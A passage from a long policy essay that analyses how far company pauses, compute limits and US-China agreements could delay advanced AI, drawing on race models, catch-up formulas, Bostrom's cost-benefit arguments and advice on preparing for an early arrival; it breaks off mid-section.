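In his second essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic's delay would use up a large part of a typical lead.

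The lead also passes quickly between companies. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on a general index of model performance, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. In November, Google said its Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents.

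Such rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. Anthropic had several unreleased models when METR assessed it, and its rivals presumably have some too. A company deciding whether to pause may therefore not know whether it is ahead. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 12 weeks behind its closest rival to 12 weeks ahead, a six-week pause delays AGI by just over two weeks on average. Half the time the company is behind, and its pause causes no delay. A quarter of the time its lead is shorter than the pause, and the delay averages three weeks. In the remaining quarter, the pause delays AGI by the full six weeks.

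Chinese companies are further behind, with their best models scoring about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Most of these companies publish their best models for anyone to download, so the gap also roughly measures the American lead over open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from a similar average of seven months and adds two, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer before release.

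American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk attributes most of the difference to what it calls drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. Followers can also buy training data for less a few months later and copy methods others have already tested.

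A follower that depends on the leader's models can't simply overtake when the leader stops, because it runs out of new models to copy. ChinaTalk gives an example in which learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies held all their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A single company would benefit less from this effect, because if Anthropic alone held back its models, Chinese companies could learn from OpenAI's and Google's instead. Chinese companies also seem to have copied most successfully in programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so the American lead in programming may be shorter than the average lead.

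Amodei applies the pause-and-lead rule to countries as well, writing in his first essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has put that lead at six to nine months, but he treats it as something to protect rather than as room to slow down, concluding that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer, and American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will never be willing to use its lead to slow down.

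### What race models predict

The pause-and-lead rule treats each company's speed as given. Economists and philosophers have also tried to model how competitors choose it.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, better information about one another's progress can also increase the risk.

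Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three equally matched companies from the Automated Coder milestone to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. If all three use half, the race takes 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint gains, they would use almost none, and the same progress would take 69 months.

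The gap is so large because a company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but shares the danger with the others. In the model, slowing down gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safer. A competing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by at least

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is how much value a reward loses for each month of delay, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, which gives about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the companies would accept a month's delay that reduced the danger by only 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize whatever the pace.

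If one company slows to the pace of the common rule by itself, the other two in the model respond by cutting the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 20 months with a 35% share, so a company that practically gives up the race delays the first arrival by about two months, compared with 51 months under the common rule.

One company holding back reduces the risk of catastrophe more than it delays advanced AI. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe when all three companies race. The chance falls to 57% if one holds back and to 6% if all three do. Most of the drop to 57% comes from assuming that each company creates a third of the danger, so one company's near-halt directly removes almost a third of it.

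When one company slows slightly, its rivals sometimes slow down too, but they speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what each company keeps regardless of who wins.

Gan says these numbers are illustrations. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of *κ* to make the companies use half their computing power for capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* produces that result. The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, so many researchers would reject the starting point. In the model, the companies start level and choose one pace for the whole race, so it can't represent a six-week pause by a company with a lead. It does suggest that the other companies' response could matter more than the length of the pause.

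In the model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies keep their best ideas secret for as long as they can, and anything they published would also reach foreign rivals.

Gan mentions another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. Firms trying to hold back over a long period need to see whether the other one is doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result, that information is dangerous, because teams in their model choose their precautions only once, and a team that discovers it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners.

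A report summarised by Fudan University reaches a similar conclusion about pauses without using a formal model. It argues that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer. It proposes a pause that begins only when leading laboratories in several countries stop together.

### Who benefits from a pause?

After Amodei's first essay, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley rejected any slowdown, arguing that it would let adversaries catch up. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly for the same reason, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He promises that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would know.

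Others suspect the companies of acting in their own interest. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, their essays were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry's leading companies shape its rules to protect themselves from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the same complaint about Amodei's second essay. He argued that only companies with large legal teams could cope with the rules Amodei proposes.

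By then Anthropic had delayed its next model, which partly answers Sacks's dare. Tech Trenches is unconvinced, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, that it had delayed a new model by "more than a month", and it described the delay as a business risk. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it presented the same delay to the public as leadership on safety. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay came out, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

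The prospectus also supports Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. In the same document, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also says its September pause hurt its competitive position.

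In reply to the broader charge of regulatory capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is taking place in front of a largely wary public. His argument is less persuasive about the details of a law, which lobbyists can still influence in private. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

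Even if Anthropic delayed its model to impress investors, rivals had six more weeks to catch up, and AGI may still arrive later. But the company's motives can show whether it would have waited anyway. If it didn't have enough chips to start in November, or needed the time to protect its trade secrets, calling the delay a safety measure didn't change the date.

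## How much delay could governments and agreements produce?

A government can make every laboratory in its territory slow down at once. Under the assumptions of one recent economic model, the United States acting alone could delay the most advanced AI by six months to two and a half years, depending mainly on how much China's progress relies on American work. The two countries have so far agreed only to talk, but a deal to slow down could produce a longer delay if each could catch the other cheating in time.

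### If compute grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how AI progress would respond if companies bought computing power more slowly. They were considering shortages of money and chips, but a legal limit on compute would have much the same effect.

They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and after a while their efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of the rate at which compute for experiments grows. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then

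*growth of the time horizon* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *growth of compute*

where *γ* is the percentage by which 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon, *λ* is how strongly extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and *β* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. All three are constants, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A milestone five doublings away, at seven months each, would then take nearly six years instead of three.

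Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown begins. The dates themselves are probably too late, because they are based on the trend from 2019 to 2025 and time horizons have grown faster since then.

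The evidence for the formula is limited. In two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the small and large models used the same algorithms, and time horizons rose with compute roughly as the formula predicts. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the estimated delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

Unlike slower growth in compute, a sudden cut followed by growth at the old rate would delay AI progress by a fixed amount without permanently slowing it. With the paper's figures of about 0.45 for *γ* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, a tenfold cut would eventually leave the time horizon about eight times shorter than it would have been. That is three doublings, or a delay of roughly 21 months at the old pace.

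*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models only the period from the Automated Coder milestone to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which lasts 18 months at full speed. Cutting the share of compute for capability research from 50% to 5% adds 15 months, for a total of 33. Both models suggest that having a tenth of the compute would delay developers by one to two years, far less than a tenfold slowdown would.

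METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which seems to conflict with Whitfill and colleagues' model. If the pace of progress has to follow the growth of compute, a company shouldn't be able to double its pace without doubling its compute growth. Anthropic may have increased its compute for experiments faster than its compute for training, which would fit the model. Or AI may now be doing enough research to speed up progress, a possibility the model leaves out by assuming that experiments are the only constraint on better algorithms. Even then, slower growth in compute would delay progress, because AI systems need compute to do research.

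### Why a fixed cap wears out

Instead of slowing the growth of compute, a government could cap the amount that anyone may use to train a model. Better algorithms would gradually defeat such a cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, developers can do ten times as much under the same cap after

ln(10) / ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

If it rises sixfold every year, developers need only about 15 months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it rises about 3.5-fold a year, which gives 22 months, but their range runs from about twofold to 37-fold. Developers would need about three and a half years at the low end and less than eight months at the high end.

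The cap would last longer if it also covered experiments. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms keep improving exponentially only if compute for experiments keeps growing. If this compute is frozen and *β* is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage rate of further improvement. Algorithms initially improving at a rate that would triple their efficiency each year would then take about eight years to become ten times as efficient. The value of *β* is only an illustration, and AI that found ideas with fewer experiments would shorten the time.

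Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Yudkowsky. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people go on using today's AI. The research ban would be harder to enforce than the limit on training runs, since a new algorithm can fit in an email.

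### How long could one country hold back?

The American lead over China limits what Washington can do alone. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, puts the lead at four to eight months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms.

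Gan turns this into a formula. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower draws level after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*, where *u* = *δ* × *G* / *a*

Here *T* is the catch-up time in months, *G* is the capability gap when the leader stops, *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying, and *a* is the capability it adds each month through its own research. The ratio *u* compares copying with original research when the leader stops. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so closing the last part of the gap depends on the follower's own research.

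With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, *u* is 3.9, so copying accounts for about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. If the follower copied nothing, it would catch up in six months. Gan's full model, in which progress accelerates, gives 81%. These shares follow from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured them directly.

By the same figures, if the United States stopped for good at the Automated Coder milestone, China would draw level after a year and then continue alone, at 13% of the speed an American company would have at the same level and date. It would reach TED-AI about 48 months after the American halt, compared with 18 months if the Americans had continued. If China had kept up entirely through its own research, it would need only 24 months. A permanent American halt would therefore delay the first TED-AI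 by between six and 30 months, with most of that range due to uncertainty about how much China's progress depends on copying.

Few American politicians would accept a delay that let China take the lead. According to Gan, the United States would have to keep at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead until it reaches TED-AI. A government thinking only of its own companies might choose even less. In Gan's model, the best rule for a country without foreign rivals is to use just 0.06%, but a racing follower would overtake a country using that rule in about 14 months.

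Some domestic rules can make the world less safe even if the leader stays ahead. The table gives the chance of catastrophe in Gan's example when the follower races at full speed.

| What the leading country does | If the first arrival ends the danger | If the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
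| Uses 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Bars its newest models from AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Caps the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two rules make the leader's own companies safer. But they slow those companies late in the race, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally powerful models while knowing less about how to control them. The right-hand column drops the assumption that the winner can stop everyone else, and without it no domestic policy in the table brings the risk below 86%.

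These percentages, like Gan's model of competing companies, are based on the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of disaster at full speed. The reason a late slowdown helps the follower doesn't depend on that figure.

### How long would an agreement hold?

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and the pause can last longer than the leader's head start. But each has to know that it could respond in time if the other secretly resumed work. Gan argues that this becomes harder every month, because both countries keep acquiring chips. A follower that cheats on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7.

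Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. To maintain that chance as the available time shrinks, both countries have to pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the available time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them.

The agreement would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign if it cost twice as much. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to each. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

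Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these months are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumes that a follower wins decisively if it passes the leader's frozen level, even temporarily. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause passes that level, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches TED-AI first. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less reason to cheat than the model assumes.

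Fear can also weaken deterrence. A country deters cheating by threatening to restart its own programme, but if it believes a race would probably kill everyone, it may prefer to stay paused even if another country cheats. At the 80% risk in the table, the threat isn't credible for the first six months, until safety research has made a race more survivable. Carlsmith hopes that shared fear would make cooperation easier, but it may not do so where cooperation depends on one country threatening to race.

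### The proposals on the table

AI Futures Project offers the US government four options for slowing domestic AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group thinks the government could order such a pause with essentially no further preparation.

A longer-lasting option would reserve 70% of each company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Because safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research, companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the 25%. A company that used that share to improve capabilities would be spending its own compute to help competitors.

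A third option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which would work the same way and is part of what Lotz describes as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If a company trained a new model every three months and each made research 10% faster than the last, a 90-day wait would set it back by almost five weeks of progress a year. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would halve the company's pace. Such rules have little effect when progress is slow but restrain an intelligence explosion, and the AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to people who doubt that one is coming.

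The group would prefer a cap on risk if officials could run it competently. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might allow a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both a cap like this and a delay of no more than 12 months, short enough that a rival could not catch up. Development usually takes 18 months in Gan's example, so it could last at most 30. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the cap allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even with all of the company's compute. If safety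 research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, this work would take more than 30 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

A government could keep both guarantees by putting all compute into safety research at first, then repeating the full-speed development schedule with the chips that had arrived in the meantime. This works if safety research is at least about 70% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, no government could honestly give both guarantees today.

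Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence and adjusting the limits over time. A limit above human level wouldn't delay AGI, but it could delay the systems that come after it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also argues that democratic governments, rather than any one laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

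The most detailed international proposal is *Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group recommends this future but doesn't predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its chips, inspectors count them, and companies train models only in audited data centres. According to *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of the plan, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

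Life during this slowdown would still change very quickly. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the summary of the interview, describes economic growth that roughly doubles every year and only 8% of people in the United States having paid work by the mid-2030s.

If the group's November forecast of an SAR in 2027 is right, a deal signed in 2029 would come after the period it was meant to control. The planned five-year halt would also last much longer than the agreements in Gan's examples, so it would need cheaper inspections, faster responses or limits on new chips.

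### Washington and Beijing

The US government has shown little interest in slowing down. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Fear of China, which led David Sacks to say that every month counts, also makes it hard to win support for a domestic limit. But the AI Futures Project argues that such a limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

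States have led American AI regulation so far, and politicians in Washington are arguing over whether federal law should override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. According to Lotz, calls for new restrictions are growing, and the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. Those changes could make domestic limits more likely, though stricter safety rules don't necessarily slow development.

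The United States and China have begun talks about AI. In September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Neither step would commit either government to a delay, but inspectors and technical tools take time to prepare. If the two governments wait for a crisis before starting, they may have to shut down most of their chips because they have no less drastic way to check on each other.

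### Would progress rebound after a pause?

After a pause, developers can use the overhang to progress faster. The table shows the results of Gan's formula for a leading country that pauses at the Automated Coder milestone while compute keeps doubling every six months, then resumes using half of its compute for capability research.

| Length of pause | Time from restart to TED-AI | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
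| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause thus delays TED-AI by only five months. The faster progress after a pause may be a bigger problem than the shortened delay. After a three-year pause, society would have less than four months to cope with changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI systems. In an extreme case, a pause could last until anyone could run a dangerous model on a home computer and nobody could control its use.

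The rebound depends on companies continuing to buy chips during the pause. If a ban on training made investors stop building data centres, fewer chips would be available when the pause ended, and a 12-month pause could delay TED-AI by close to 12 months. But companies might still want chips to serve customers, and the AI Futures Project's first option encourages that. The group admits that an international pause would build up excess chips, which it calls "dry tinder". It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that these chips could not be used in a sudden race if the agreement collapsed.

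Governments could also limit how fast companies resume development after a pause. If compute quadruples during a year-long pause, a company will need only an eighth of its chips to progress as fast as it did before with half of them. Limiting development to that eighth would preserve the full 12-month delay and leave the remaining chips for customers and safety research. This would work only if the agreement outlasted the pause and no rival was racing.

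A pause followed by a fast restart could still be safer than no pause if researchers used the time well. In Gan's model, a three-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%, despite the rush afterwards. This assumes that safety lessons from the paused models still apply to much more capable ones, and that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Someone who doubts that the lessons carry over has reason to worry much more about the overhang.

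### Is the delay worth having?

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence under human control could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so each year of delay could result in some 62 million more deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease deciding whether to have an operation that might kill them.

He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and that success would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Building it raises average life expectancy as long as

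(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

People who delay superintelligence can still build it later, so Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research makes it less dangerous. He usually recommends launching immediately if the risk is low and waiting a few years at most if it is higher. Both very fast and very slow safety research favour a short wait, because fast research soon reduces the risk enough and slow research reduces it too little to justify waiting longer. Longer waits make sense if people value the near future more than the distant future, or if they would not risk their present lives for a chance of much longer ones.

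Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so most people alive today would survive a wait of a few years. If the risk from AI is 20%, Bostrom's death rate makes another year of waiting worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points, while 0.6 points would be enough at the actual rate.

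Bostrom also deliberately leaves future generations out of the argument, to study the interests of people already alive. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count. A catastrophe would then also prevent every later life, so almost any lasting reduction in the risk could justify a year's wait. People who think we can't wrong those who will never exist can reject this reply, but they still have to consider today's children, who have more to lose from taking the risk early and are more likely than the old and the sick to live through a delay.

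A benefit to the average person doesn't obviously entitle anyone to risk the lives of people who object. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a dangerous superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that different groups would want different launch dates, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier one.

In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. He also thinks decision-makers may find it easier to lengthen that pause than to change when AGI becomes possible.

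A national government could delay advanced AI only while its companies were still ahead. In Gan's example, a rival always needs at least 9.9 months to catch up with a leader that races at full speed, so the leader has time to pause for several months at the end. For the multi-year pauses in some of Bostrom's scenarios, the leader would need its rival's agreement.

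## Why prepare for an early arrival when the date is uncertain?

One engineer can delay AGI by minutes, a leading company by weeks and governments perhaps by a few years. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so most people have to prepare for a date they can neither predict nor change. Many think governments should prepare for an early arrival even if it is unlikely, because being caught unprepared could be far worse than preparing too soon. This argument is convincing for some safety measures and much weaker for other policies. For one person's savings and education, it can even favor preparing for a late arrival.

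### The argument from unequal costs

In its simplest form, the argument is that preparation is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that AGI arrives early, *L* is the loss that the preparation would avert if it did, and *C* is the cost of preparing.

A government that wants a team to test new AI models for dangerous abilities can easily meet this condition. Say the team would cost $500 million and would avert $10 billion of damage if AGI arrived before 2029. Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert by then. At those odds, the team averts four times its cost on average:

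0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion

The same odds would not justify retraining two million office workers for manual trades before any of them had lost a job. At $20,000 each, the training would cost $40 billion. If it saved each worker $50,000 in lost earnings after an early arrival, the average benefit would be only half the cost:

0.2 × $100 billion = $20 billion

The amounts are only illustrations, but dividing *C* by *L* gives the chance of an early arrival needed to justify the spending, which is 5% for the testing team and 40% for the retraining. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%, would pay for both, while Erdil would pay only for the team. So they could set up the team together without agreeing on the date.

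The calculation changes if the preparation is useful whenever AGI arrives, or if it can wait. A testing team would also find problems in today's models, and Sarma and colleagues count testing, technical talent and monitoring as assets whenever AGI arrives. These benefits lower the real cost of preparing early. But a government that could set up the team in six months, and would see AGI coming a year ahead, would lose nothing by waiting. *L* should therefore include only the losses that preparing now would avert and preparing later would not.

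People can also use this argument to defend almost any spending, as Sarma and colleagues warn. If early arrival had a 20% chance of happening and would lead to a disaster that did $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year, a $10 billion programme would pass the test by preventing just 0.05% of the damage. Nobody could measure such a small effect, so anyone could claim it for a favourite project. A government with a limited budget would do better to rank measures by how much loss each dollar averts than to fund everything that passes.

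The harm from preparing too much is also easy to miss, whereas a failure to prepare is obvious after a disaster. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, barriers to open-source development and limits that weaken AI's use in defence. Researchers may also drop projects that the rules make too difficult, and nobody can count the discoveries they would have made.

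### Which policies should assume an early date?

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the earlier plausible dates only in safety and security. They suggest different timing for other policies.

| Policy | What should decide its timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Demonstrated abilities, and the earlier plausible dates | A dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists |
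| Research, training of experts, computing infrastructure | No forecast; support should be steady | These take years to build, and interruptions waste money |
| Help for workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Governments can measure the effects and respond |

A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even before it goes on sale. Officials therefore need access to new models before release, and staff who know how to test them. If AGI is decades away, the government will have built this testing service too soon, but if AGI is close and the service doesn't exist, the first sign of danger could be an attack.

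The advice to support research steadily is not entirely neutral. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for American policymakers and want the United States to keep its lead in AI. Someone who wants AGI to arrive later would object that steady support for AI research helps AGI arrive sooner.

The advice on workers depends most on the date. Waiting for evidence of job losses makes sense if the losses build up over years, but Sarma and colleagues admit that AI could replace many office workers so suddenly that retraining would not help. Even a slower response needs groundwork, because more generous unemployment insurance, training places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs can take years to legislate and organise.

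A government could therefore prepare the training before it trains anyone. In the earlier example, it might spend $2 billion on courses, teachers and a way of enrolling people quickly. If that prevented even $30 billion of the $100 billion loss after an early arrival, the average benefit would be $6 billion, three times the cost.

Governments also need to know when to change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering them if AI can complete multi-week software projects alone or automates more than half of AI research. But they don't want such thresholds to trigger automatic responses, because people dispute what each one means and the right response depends on the circumstances. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. That history could equally support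 binding triggers, since officials seem to have ignored milestones when they were free to.

Preparations have little value if they aren't ready when AGI arrives, so an earlier date makes quick measures more valuable and can make slow ones worthless. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their own proposals would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They recommend starting immediately with whatever can be done fastest.

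### What can't wait

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving ten times as fast. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Technology might speed up tenfold, but people's thinking and institutions would not, so decisions made in advance would matter more.

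A sceptic might reply that superintelligence will make most preparation pointless, because if it escapes human control, nothing else will matter, and if it doesn't, people can ask it to solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, expanding the manual search today will help only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the intelligence explosion, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

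Some problems will probably arise before superintelligence does. A group of people could use much weaker AI to seize control of a country. If they succeeded, they would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Other measures have to start early because they take a long time. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and faster AI would not necessarily make them agree sooner. Politicians and company heads also stay in their posts for years. The American senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, which is after many forecast dates for AGI. Voters may therefore already have chosen some of the people who will have to respond to AGI.

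Some opportunities may disappear altogether. AI researchers can influence their employers because the companies need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed limits. In 2026, the 1,134 people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter could threaten to strike, but the threat would be empty once AI could do their jobs.

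Countries can also make some bargains only while they don't know who will win. Take two rivals with equal chances of controlling superintelligence, and assume that each gets less additional benefit from every further gain in resources. If the benefit rises with the square root of a country's share, a guaranteed half is worth 71% of what everything would be worth, because

√0.5 ≈ 0.71

An even chance of getting everything is worth only half as much as getting everything for certain, so both countries should prefer to promise in advance to share. Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to offer the other anything. It might also break an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

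They argue that much of this preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. For example, a company can promise to add safeguards only if a test shows that its model has a particular dangerous ability. Until then, it pays for little more than the tests. They compare waiting for certainty with trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the door. But insurers can set a fair price because they know roughly how often houses burn down. Nobody has a similar record of intelligence explosions, so the comparison supports cheap measures better than expensive ones.

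Preparation can be useful even to people who have no influence over the date. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed in 2025 that British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. A department that approves secure systems and trains its staff now will not delay AGI, but the staff may make better decisions when they have less time to think.

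### Does effort count for more if AI arrives early?

Some people who work on AI safety plan as if AGI will arrive early even if they think a later date is more likely. They argue that if it did arrive early, few others would be ready and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher, so each person could do more good.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes this. It defines "leverage" as the good a person's work could be expected to do if AI arrived at a given date. A person deciding what to work on should multiply this by the probability of that date. The note compares three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

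A later date would give safety organisations time to train more staff and raise more money. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, from which many of them draw support, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Researchers would also understand the problem better, and AI would probably improve more slowly after it automated research, which would give governments more warning. But if governments and other funders had also joined the effort by then, each extra person would add less.

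Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Mia and Will, who helped write the note, each guessed the chances that civilisation would avoid other failures if AI did not take over. Each row of the table assumes success in the rows above it, so multiplying the chances in the first four rows gives a rough value for the future.

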